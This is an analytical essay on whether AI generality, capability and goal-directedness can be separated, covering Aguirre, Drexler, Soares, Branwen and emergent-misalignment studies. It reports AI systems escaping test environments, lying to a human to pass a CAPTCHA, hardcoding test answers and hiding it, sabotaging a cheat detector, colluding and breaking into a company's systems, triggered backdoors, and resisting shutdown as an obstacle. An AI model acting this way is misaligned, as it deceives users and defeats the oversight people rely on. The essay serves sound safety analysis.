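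Aguirre's rules would require registration, audits and a safety case, but the developer could keep training the chatbot the same way. Bengio and colleagues would replace that training because they want to remove the preferences it creates. If a chatbot with aims of its own could persuade people to act for it, Aguirre's safe harbour for passive systems would be too generous.

Conversely, a predictor with no goals could run a power grid unattended, using fixed rules to turn its forecasts into actions. Aguirre would count that system as autonomous. Bengio and colleagues might find no goal in it, but they would still worry about its affordances.

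### Composite systems and human control

Aguirre argues that people could get much of what they want from AGI by combining AI models with ordinary software. Some parts might be black boxes, but none would be close to AGI. Only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would remain "strictly controllable". He credits the modular approach to several researchers, including Eric Drexler.

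*Keep the Future Human* sets two requirements for control. People must be closely involved in the work and make the key decisions. Where the system acts by itself, it must come with a guarantee limiting what it can do, consisting of a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Aguirre hopes to get such guarantees from mathematical proofs about software, but so far these proofs work only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

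A drug company could connect a model that proposes molecules, a planner that schedules experiments and a program that operates a laboratory robot, with a chemist approving each batch before the robot makes it. If there are 1,000 batches in an eight-hour day, the chemist has less than 30 seconds for each. The chemist also needs a way to check proposals without relying on the system's own explanation, which becomes harder as the system gets better at chemistry than the chemist. A chemist who approves batches one at a time could also miss a danger that appears only when someone combines them.

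*Meaningful human control* describes one account of what such control requires. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and each of its actions must be traceable to at least one person who has a proper moral understanding of the situation and of the system's effects. A rushed signature would probably fail the second condition. Regulators also have no settled standard to adopt. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, proposed common principles because approaches to applying the idea seemed to be diverging.

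The guarantee also has to cover the composite as a whole. If each of 50 parts has at most a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is at most one in 200. This figure doesn't cover harm that occurs while every part works as specified, for example when the planner correctly schedules a dangerous experiment that the first model correctly described.

The most serious problem is that the company could remove the approval step without retraining anything, and competition would give it a reason to. Under Aguirre's test, a system already has strong autonomy if people can easily adapt it to act without oversight, so the composite would belong in RT-3, with AGI, unless the approval step were hard to remove. His proposed chips could enforce a limit on computation, but they couldn't detect whether the chemist had read the form. The claim about composites is plausible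 where people make a few slow decisions that they understand, and nobody can bypass those people. It is much weaker where the system is valuable because it makes decisions faster than people can.

### Reception in 2025 and 2026

The idea of building AI as a tool has won wider support than Aguirre's rules. A meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 took its name from Aguirre's essay, and the preamble written for the meeting also opens *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published that March. The declaration calls for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools". More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The signatories include Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the former Obama adviser Susan Rice and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman.

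The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. It also calls for legal liability for developers and for criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. But it contains no three-property test, tiers or limits on computation. It calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems, general or not, whenever it isn't obvious that people can control them. A narrow trading agent might need that review and still qualify for one of Aguirre's safe harbours.

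The Future of Life Institute (2026), the nonprofit that published Aguirre's essay, surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026. Given a choice between opposing statements, 80 per cent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10 per cent preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The poll is evidence of broad sympathy for the first position, which the institute campaigns for, but the institute didn't ask voters to weigh the drawbacks of Aguirre's specific rules.

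Critics of the concept of AGI argue that people disagree about what counts as intelligence partly because they hold different values. That would cause trouble in court, where a company facing strict liability would have a strong incentive to deny that its product was general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to sorting systems into narrow and general also applies, because a safe harbour requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a system qualifies. Aguirre accepts that his categories are points on continuous spectra and that no existing definition would get everyone to agree on when AGI had arrived.

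Some of Aguirre's own examples show how hard it would be to distinguish narrow systems from general ones. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but he notes that doing it reliably takes extensive knowledge of the world. He also expects developers to train a fairly general model and then specialise it until it is superhuman in a narrower field. Such a product would be sold for a narrow purpose but might still be able to do many other things.

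Autonomy is even harder to assess when a system is sold because customers can change it afterwards. Aguirre's liability rule partly addresses this by requiring a passive system to stay passive "even under modest modification". This gives developers a reason to make their models hard to convert into agents, but a court would still have to decide how much modification counts as modest.

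## Drexler's account of superintelligent services without a single agent

Aguirre's idea of getting the benefits of AGI from many connected parts comes partly from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could outperform people at every task without any single system performing them all. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which a single agent improves itself until nobody can stop it.

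Drexler's alternative to a single superintelligent agent is comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job for someone. The collection is general and highly capable, but no part of it needs its own plans for the world.

### A service that builds other services

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Drexler's standard example is machine translation. A translator takes in text, returns it in another language, and then stops. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to choose words.

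Software developers routinely separate learning from acting, so a capable AI doesn't have to keep learning as it works, the way a person does. A car company, for example, can collect recordings from its whole fleet, train a new version of the driving software in one place, test it and send it to every car. No car learns anything by itself, but with a thousand cars on the road, the company gathers experience a thousand times as fast as one car could.

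Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities. A collection of services has this ability if some of them build other services. When a client asks for something that no existing system can do, development services work out what the client means, then design, test and release a new system. Another service could coordinate the rest behind one interface, so the collection might look to a user like a single all-purpose assistant. Agents, such as self-driving cars, are only one kind of product that clients can order.

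The same reasoning covers AI research, which people do as a series of tasks, such as searching for better network designs. AI can gradually take over each task, and better AI then speeds up the research that produces better AI, without any system rewriting itself. Drexler thinks people could keep control without slowing this loop, because a new training method affects the world only when somebody builds an application with it. That is true only if the research systems can't act outside the laboratory's computers in the meantime.

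Drexler's explanation of why a superhuman service wouldn't seek power starts from Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A highly intelligent AI could therefore have a goal that ends within seconds, whereas instrumental convergence applies to goals about the indefinite future. An AI translator that stopped to acquire more servers would only finish its sentence later, and developers who optimise for speed and cost would tend to remove the habit. Drexler writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is a good argument against distractions that use a lot of time or computation, but it is weaker against a long-range aim that a network picked up by accident and that took almost no computation to keep.

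A service that works on a narrow subject can still have an unbounded task. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a system trying to play the best possible game of chess could have reason to turn every available resource into chess-playing machinery, because that goal sets no limit on effort. A service therefore needs limits on its time, resources and effects, however specialised it is.

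### Designing a pump without an agent

Suppose a hospital wants a better infusion pump, a machine that delivers medicine into a vein at a controlled rate. Drexler describes a general arrangement for engineering design, which would divide the work roughly as follows:

1. A conversation service discusses the pump with hospital staff, using speech, sketches and earlier designs, and produces an informal description.
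2. A second service turns the description into exact requirements, such as flow rates, weight and cost, and goes back to the staff when requirements conflict.
3. Design services generate candidate pumps, simulate them and score them. The scoring includes requirements that nobody thought to mention, for example that the pump shouldn't burn the patient.
4. Other services look for flaws in the best candidates, predict what people would object to and report the risks to the hospital and regulators.
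5. The hospital chooses a design, or none.
6. Development services use reports from working pumps to improve the design tools.

None of these services has the job of improving itself or bringing the world into some preferred state. A single agent would have to carry out much the same steps internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

The hospital's choice protects it only if the advice is honest, and a superhuman adviser could be very good at getting its advice accepted. Drexler proposes changing what developers optimise for. Suppose a design would be worth 10 units to the hospital if adopted, and an honest report has a 30 per cent chance of persuading the hospital while a misleading one has a 90 per cent chance. An adviser scored on results averages 3 if it is honest and 9 if it misleads. An adviser scored on how well the design would work *if the hospital adopted it* scores 10 either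 way, so it gains nothing by misleading. This rule resembles consequence-invariant training, since neither rewards a system for getting people to act on its answers. Drexler concedes that competition could undermine the rule, because developers who compete for customers may end up selecting the most appealing adviser.

The critics in step 4 might also cooperate with the designers to deceive the hospital. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and that developers can make it harder. They can use many systems, any one of which could expose the rest, and give them different training and opposed objectives. They can also start each system afresh on every problem and tell it only what it needs to know. These measures would make collusion much less likely, but they would do little about a mistake that all the services shared.

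Drexler extends the approach to curing cancer, a standard example of a dangerous instruction. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Real biomedical research is split among laboratories, project managers, reviewers, regulators, doctors and patients. Services could automate much of this work without any of them having "cure cancer" as its goal, and the law already requires human oversight at several stages.

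### Which parts of the three-property claim Drexler holds

In his services model, Drexler defends only part of the three-property claim. He argues that a system with a bounded task can be superhumanly capable, and know about nearly everything, without having any reason to seek power. This supports removing goal-directedness from an individual system, or at least removing goals that reach far into the future. He treats limiting a system's knowledge as a further precaution, which isn't practical for some tasks, such as translation.

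Drexler accepts that a collection of AI services could be unsafe. Combinations of services could produce complex agent behaviours, "up to and including those of unitary AGI systems". Somebody might do this deliberately, or it might happen by accident, much as evolution produced purposeful animals from simpler ancestors. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. One of his examples is a learning system with internet access and the objective of increasing the money in certain accounts. It could bet on a company's shares falling, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall.

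Drexler accepts that people may still build dangerous agents. In one chapter of the 2019 report, he argues that general agents "offer no compelling value", because services could do the same work. But he ends the chapter by acknowledging that services would make such agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. Looking back in 2023, he said that, on his model, dangerous superintelligent agents could be fairly easy to create and might be impossible to prevent, which is blunter than the report but consistent with it. He also said that he took the dangers of agents for granted and wanted to add services to the discussion.

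Goals can also come from the clients. Drexler expects human organisations that use AI services to pursue resources, better technology and their own survival, even if no service does. He compares the resulting pressures to those in an economy, which can push in a direction without having a will. His argument therefore supports the three-property claim for single systems with bounded tasks, but gives much less reassurance about what people and programs might do with those systems.

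### Supercapabilities, superpowers and a prepared world

Because Drexler expects dangerous agents to exist, he needs a separate argument that they wouldn't take over. Bostrom listed abilities that could give an AI a decisive advantage, including hacking, persuasion, strategic planning and developing technology, and called them superpowers. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at any time.

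Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AI that could break into any computer now in use would have a supercapability, but it would have a hacking superpower only if the defenders had nothing comparable. If equally capable services had already found and repaired the weaknesses in the world's software, the same AI might fail to break in. Drexler notes that mathematical proofs already guarantee certain security properties of at least one working operating system.

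Whether a system has a superpower depends on what everyone else can do, not only on its own generality, capability and goal-directedness. An agent could be general, superhuman and determined to take control, and still fail because the world had prepared for it. This is compatible with the claim that a takeover requires all three properties. But a regulator who followed Drexler would pay as much attention to the state of the world's defences as to the properties of any new system.

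Preparation would begin before a dangerous agent existed. AI services would play both attackers and defenders in simulations that favoured the attackers. People would then build the defences that worked, with far more computers and equipment than seemed necessary. Afterwards, other services would watch the physical resources of untrusted actors closely enough to establish an upper limit on what each could do, and step in when one came too close to posing a threat. The security services wouldn't need to understand human values in general, because each would have a bounded job and people would choose the policies.

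Drexler prefers this plan to building one powerful agent with good values and letting it take charge. He thinks that people could never agree on a definition of human values or trust a system to optimise the world for them, and that powerful states might try to stop the project.

Drexler's plan depends on superhuman services arriving before superhuman agents, and on people spending heavily on defence while the threat is still hypothetical. He says that services will come first, or readily could. The claim that they readily could is weaker, since a company with the means to build defensive services could build an agent instead.

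The balance of capability might also fail. Drexler warns that rapid progress with proprietary research tools could open wide gaps between the leading group and everyone else. That group, or an agent that escaped its control, could then have superpowers. A state that kept a breakthrough in computer chips secret might gain a similar advantage. Even a balance between two equally capable sides might be unstable if whichever attacked first would probably win, because each would be afraid to wait.

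A defence this thorough would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. It would need detailed information about what people and organisations were doing, and its operators could become very hard to remove from power. Drexler wants the security services to be impartial, but he acknowledges that his sketch doesn't settle which laws and institutions would keep them that way, or how the world would move to these arrangements. The prepared-world argument shows that a superhuman agent wouldn't automatically win, but it offers little evidence that the world will prepare.

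### Whether services can do long, open-ended work

Running a company or defending a country has no clear end, unlike designing a pump. If services were much worse than agents at such open-ended work, there would be strong pressure to build agents.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander found Drexler's general picture persuasive but raised three doubts. First, some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people rely on general common sense to do them. Second, training an AI in a simulated world, much as evolution trained animals, might produce agents more easily than services. Third, thinking well may require agency, since a good researcher keeps deciding which books to read and which part of a problem to tackle next.

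Drexler has at least a partial answer to each of these doubts. He accepts that some services need broad knowledge of the world, but says that they can apply it to a bounded task, as a translator does. He accepts that training in lifelike settings may be necessary and brings particular risks, but argues that an AI can learn humanlike skills without acquiring humanlike life goals. He doesn't fully resolve the third doubt. His design services search creatively, so they must choose where to look. He would say that those choices end with the task, which is reasonable for an afternoon's search through pump designs but becomes less convincing as the task gets longer and the system has to choose its own intermediate aims.

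Alexander also expected that a service that only gives people plans would be less effective than an agent that carries them out, and that this would eventually create pressure to build the agent. He wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. Drexler's main reason is that the decisions that must be made fast are usually not the important ones. He accepts that AI will take direct control of missile defence and high-speed trading, where people are too slow. But a government can take months over its strategy and still authorise an instant response in advance, as American nuclear planners have done. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also offer several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could quickly choose one.

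This works best for heads of government, who make few decisions and guard their authority. A business makes thousands of decisions a day that fall between split-second reactions and grand strategy. Managers who had to approve each one would be as rushed as the chemist approving drug batches under Aguirre's proposal, and they would have the same reason to drop the approval step. The cancer example has the same problem, since checking the separate research tasks might take people hours or months. Most people would probably accept that delay for safety, but a company racing a rival might not.

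Engineers could divide a ten-year project into thousands of bounded tasks, each done by a service that forgets everything afterwards, but someone or something would still have to remember the project's overall aim, notice when circumstances change and decide what to do next. If a program with lasting memory does this instead of people, the combination is an agent, even though every other part has a bounded task. Drexler allows for this when he says that no bright line separates services from agents, but it means that a safe project could become unsafe if a program took over the coordination from people.

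The Slate Star Codex review also makes the services model sound tamer than it is. Drexler's report describes extensive automation of AI research as the natural consequence of current trends and says it could make progress extremely fast, which might leave people much less time to build the defences his argument relies on. The review instead describes automating every part of AI research as a strange project that nobody would choose first.

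### The forecast and the agents of 2025 and 2026

The report appeared in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. By 2023 Drexler had acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought his framework fitted well, because developers could adapt a general model to a particular job with extra training or instructions. Language models had also learned much without acting in the world, which supported his distinction between learning and doing.

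Drexler made larger concessions about agents. In the 2019 report, he had argued that a general agent would be unnecessarily hard to build, since it would have to fit every function into one system. He thought language models had weakened that argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected. A model without goals of its own could readily play the part of an agent, including a dangerous one, if someone prompted it to. Even so, he expected reckless, malicious or power-hungry people to be the main threat.

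The agent products of 2025 and 2026 typically combine a general language model with a scaffold, tools and a written goal. Many still fit Drexler's services model. A coding agent that repairs a fault, reports what it did and stops is a bounded service. Drexler expected clients to order agents of this kind, so their existence doesn't refute his model. His prediction that broad ability would come mainly from combining specialized parts has held up less well, since many products now rely on one model with many skills. His claim that people would have little practical reason to want general agents also looks doubtful, because customers value handing over a whole job without first dividing it up, and one general agent can take on many kinds of job.

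Multi-agent systems look more like what Drexler described. Often one agent divides a job among several others, which work in parallel and return their results. But the agents are often copies of the same model working toward the same goal, and they may share files and remember earlier steps. Drexler's list of conditions that make collusion easier includes similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that every participant can observe. He pointed out in 2023 that developers can make copies of a model differ through training and prompting, and that they don't have to provide memory or communication. However, developers who want agents to finish long projects have a strong incentive to provide both.

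## The reply that the three properties cannot be kept apart

Some writers think that whatever makes an AI more capable or more useful also pushes it toward pursuing goals, and they see the pressure to give agents memory and communication as one example. If they are right, the three-property claim could be true and still offer no protection, because a general and highly capable system without goals wouldn't stay that way.

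The reply rests on three arguments, about what long tasks require, what customers will pay for, and how narrow training affects a neural network. Any one of them could fail without the others failing.

### What long tasks demand

In 2023, some people pointed out that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would admit their mistake. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for warning about superintelligence, replied that the models were also bad at long projects, such as large pieces of original engineering, and that this was nearly the same fact as their not seeming to want anything.

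Any long project in the real world runs into unforeseen problems. To finish it, a system has to notice each problem, find a way around it and return to the same target. A system that picked a new target after every setback would rarely reach its original one. To an outside observer, repeatedly returning to the same target looks like wanting something.

Soares developed the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they count an AI as "wanting" an outcome if it reliably steers the world toward that outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has feelings.

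A designer can't get around the argument by asking for a complete plan at the start. If one surprise might or might not happen in each week of a 26-week project, a plan that covered every case would need 2²⁶ branches, or about 67 million. Something has to work out each next step as results come in, and Soares thinks that whatever does this is what people would need to make safe.

He adds that the target a system ends up pursuing needn't be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want things that usually led to descendants, such as good food, warmth and admiration, and later invented contraception. If AI training goes wrong in a similar way, developers may not find out until the system is capable enough to pursue its real target by new means. People who tried to switch it off would then be an obstacle to that target.

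Yudkowsky and Soares offer some early signs of this in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of the supplement. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Both cases show ingenuity, but on tasks that testers had set. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence for the point about targets. It sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers, which was not what users wanted, and users reported that it hid the cheating in other files.

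### A six-month task, step by step

To see how goal-directed an AI system must be to do a long task, suppose a hospital asks one to move its patient records to a new database over six months without losing any.

1. The system surveys the old database and writes a schedule.
2. It writes and tests programs that convert the records.
3. In week nine, the company that runs the new database changes its format, and half the programs stop working.
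4. In week 14, two departments hold conflicting records for the same patients, a problem the schedule never mentioned.
5. In week 20, the hospital runs short of money and cancels the project.

The first two steps need only good planning, and they end with a document or a working program, as Drexler's services do. In week nine, something has to recognise that the project is off course, which it can do only if it still has the target to compare against. Resolving the conflicting records requires understanding why the hospital wants the move.

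However, a scaffold could store the target outside the AI model, in a written brief that it shows each morning to a fresh copy of the model. The scaffold and the model together would keep returning to the same target, as Soares says they must, but the model itself would only answer questions about planning.

This difference matters after the cancellation. If the target is in the brief, the hospital can rewrite the brief, and the next copy of the model will plan an orderly shutdown. If the target has become part of the model, the rewritten brief is an obstacle to reaching it. Soares's definition of wanting covers both cases, since both systems steer around problems toward an outcome. The usual argument for expecting takeover needs the second kind of system, whose aim survives a change of instructions.

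So the inference from long tasks to wanting is sound for the whole arrangement but doubtful for the model, and how doubtful depends on how developers train it. If they reward the model only when the records arrive safely after six months, they strengthen whatever produces that result, which may include a lasting attachment to the target. If a person instead rates each hour's work by whether it seems sensible, training is much less likely to produce such an attachment. The second method may also be worse at finding good moves that look strange at first. Nobody knows how much worse, but a large difference would support Soares's argument, because developers would then be under pressure to reward final results.

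### Longer tasks since 2023

Models have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

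Simpler skills may underlie such gains. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) proposes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before success at long tasks, and uses small artificial tests of each to predict scores on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, where 1 is perfect. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

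This is roughly what Soares would predict, since adapting to surprises is central to his account. But the results are preliminary, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything, which produces high correlations even between unrelated skills. A model could also use its adaptability to pursue whatever target its instructions contained.

The most worrying case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

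This supports Soares on an important point, because the agents treated a barrier that people meant to keep as one more problem to solve, although their task was only a test. It also weakens Drexler's hope that bounded tasks leave no reason to seek power, because a short task led to unauthorised access on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own. On METR's account, their aim came from the test, and nothing suggests that they would have kept pursuing it in an unrelated job.

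### Why people buy and build agents

Even if a capable model could remain a passive adviser, its owners might not want it to. Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), against a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it for the driver to accept or ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on it. Branwen thinks that agents will outperform such tools in use and will also learn better.

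The argument about use starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction *f* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. For example, if human approval takes half the time in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. Removing the person therefore becomes more valuable as the AI improves.

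The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, they were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen argues that a system that can choose the data it learns from may need far less of it. Suppose a system has to find a cut-off point between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, and can learn whether any given number lies above or below it. With numbers drawn at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 examples. If it can choose the numbers, it can test the midpoint of the remaining range each time and finish in about ten.

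The same advantage appears when there is almost no data for a skill. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would learn little about gripping. An agent can make its best attempt, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself.

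Branwen also gives what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is correct, but it compares only performance. The set of possible agents also includes every dangerous one, so a buyer who cares about safety could still reasonably choose a tool.

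A bigger weakness of the learning argument is its broad notion of an action. Branwen counts attention, which lets a network concentrate on some parts of its input, as an action, along with methods for choosing which training examples to study next. These choices can make a predictor much better without giving it any preference about the outside world. Choosing which chemical to synthesise is different because it has effects in a laboratory. The argument shows that capable systems will make many choices while they learn, but most of those choices needn't involve the kind of goals that matter for takeover.

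### What developers trained and sold

Events in 2025 and 2026 have tended to support the argument about use. Yudkowsky and Soares collect several examples in the book's supplement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its 2025 developer conference around agents, xAI advertised its Grok 3 model in similar terms, and Google announced an agent that could watch a user do a task once and then plan similar ones. These are sales pitches, but they show what large companies thought customers would buy, and the products have since become common.

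The argument about learning has a more mixed record. Language models learned a great deal without acting in the world, as Drexler's account would suggest. Branwen allows for this, writing that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results, is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But training on prediction took AI much further than someone reading the essay in 2016 would probably have guessed.

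Developers then found that reinforcement learning greatly improved models trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that rewarding such a model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems raised its average score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The reward depended on the answer being right, not on any effect in the world, so this kind of training doesn't obviously teach a system to seek power. Training an agent to finish software projects or operate a computer comes closer, because the reward then depends on what the agent's actions bring about.

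Demand for agents also doesn't determine whether the underlying model has goals. Customers want a system that does the job autonomously, and a company could provide one by putting a scaffold around a predictor that has no goals, as Lu and Bengio propose. Branwen's economic argument is therefore strong against Aguirre's hope that general, capable systems will stay passive, but weaker against Scientist AI, which would lose customers only if goal-free predictors turned out to be worse components.

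### Narrow training with broad effects

A developer might instead try to leave out generality by training a model for one job. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a general model this way can change its behaviour far outside the job.

Researchers further trained GPT-4o, OpenAI's general language model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Because the researchers selected the questions, 20 per cent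 isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The control experiments are more informative than the headline number. A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The flaws in the code therefore weren't enough to cause the change. It seems to have happened because the assistant in the examples was harming a user who trusted it, and the model generalised from that to other ways of being harmful.

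The change could also stay hidden. The researchers trained another model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers around 50 per cent of the time with the phrase and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. A developer who tested this model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and more than 99 per cent were coherent, so it is unlikely that the training had merely scrambled the models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

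In both studies, researchers deliberately chose harmful data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to an accident that might happen in a company. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's own training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of runs. Further safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversation, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

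These experiments are good evidence that narrow training doesn't make a general model narrow. A regulator who classified one of Aguirre's specialised general models by its intended job could miss changes in its other behaviour. The experiments are much weaker evidence about systems that were narrow from the start. A program that learned only from protein data has no human characters to imitate, so training it badly would make its predictions about proteins worse.

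They also provide only limited evidence about goals. A model that praises the enslavement of humans in answer to a question isn't necessarily trying to bring it about. The sabotage is more serious, because the model's actions served an end that its users hadn't set. Even there, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple change to the training instructions removed much of the problem. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. Spillover depends partly on what the training implies about the assistant's character, which developers have some control over.

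### What coherence does and doesn't prove

People sometimes argue, more ambitiously, that intelligence by itself implies goals. The argument starts with a trader who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If the trader will pay a penny for each improvement, three trades bring back the original drink and the trader has lost three pence. According to theorems about such losses, a reasoner who avoids them must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A superintelligent AI would presumably avoid them, so it seems to follow that it would single-mindedly pursue a goal.

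Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), showed that this last step fails. Take any system at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action the system might take next. Define its utility function as

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It counts as a perfect utility maximiser, but it has no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The theorems become informative only if the utility function is about states of the world, which is not one of their assumptions.

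Some defenders reply that training supplies the goal-directedness. When developers reward a system for the result at the end of a task, aimless behaviour scores badly and behaviour directed at results survives. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns how people train AI rather than intelligence as such. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness, but holds that coherence arguments still suggest some pressure toward it. A system that already has muddled preferences about the world could satisfy them better by making them consistent, and would then pursue them more effectively.

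Shah separates the claim that intelligence implies goals from the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems, and his objection applies only to the first. It doesn't affect Branwen's economic argument. It doesn't refute Soares either, because a robot that only twitches never finishes a six-month project. But anyone who says capability and goals must go together needs evidence about particular tasks and training methods, because the mathematics doesn't show that they must.

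### Capable systems without goals, and laws against agents

AlphaFold is the usual example of great capability without goals. It predicts a protein's shape much faster than a laboratory could measure it, but it doesn't encounter surprises along the way or have a project to resume after them. It shows that not every superhuman ability brings goals with it, and Soares never claimed otherwise. His argument is about tasks in which unexpected obstacles keep arising, and AlphaFold doesn't do such tasks.

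Much useful work lies between predicting a protein's structure and running a hospital's computer project. Designing a rocket engine is difficult, but a system could search through designs and test them in simulation. Building and flying the rocket would mean dealing with delays, broken parts and disputes with suppliers. If much of the value of advanced AI comes from work like the design stage, people could get that value without long-running agents. Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training is an attempt to extend this separation of capability from goal-directedness beyond narrow predictors to a general one.

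Law could also hold back agents that are in demand. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Regulators sometimes resist such pressure. Autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for decades, and airlines would save money with fewer crew, but regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets.

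Aviation has some advantages that AI lacks. An inspector can count the pilots, whereas human approval inside a company, like that of the chemist checking drug batches, is much harder to verify. Aguirre's limits on computation are meant to give regulators something they can count. Verification is harder still in military competition, because a government that restricts its own agents can't be sure that a rival has done the same. Branwen points out that American officials once insisted on a human decision in every drone strike, but by 2019 had begun to discuss weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

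A ban on building agents also wouldn't stop goals from arising by accident. The developers in the cheating experiment would not have violated such a ban. To prevent spillover, regulators would have to examine how a company trains its models and how widely it tests them, as well as what it sells.

### How to find out whether capability and goals separate

A direct test would give a model a long project and change the target halfway through. Researchers could then count the actions that still served the old target, including attempts to delay or avoid the change. If each new generation of models handled much longer projects and still dropped the old target at once, that would be strong evidence against Soares. If attachment to old targets grew with task length, that would support him. The test would have to closely resemble ordinary work, since a model that recognised the test might give up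 the old target only while people were watching.

Users of coding agents run a rough version of this test every day. They set a target, then replace it with another, and the agent usually switches to the new one. This is mild evidence that current systems take their targets mainly from instructions. The evidence would be stronger if the projects lasted months and the agent had something to gain by reaching the first target.

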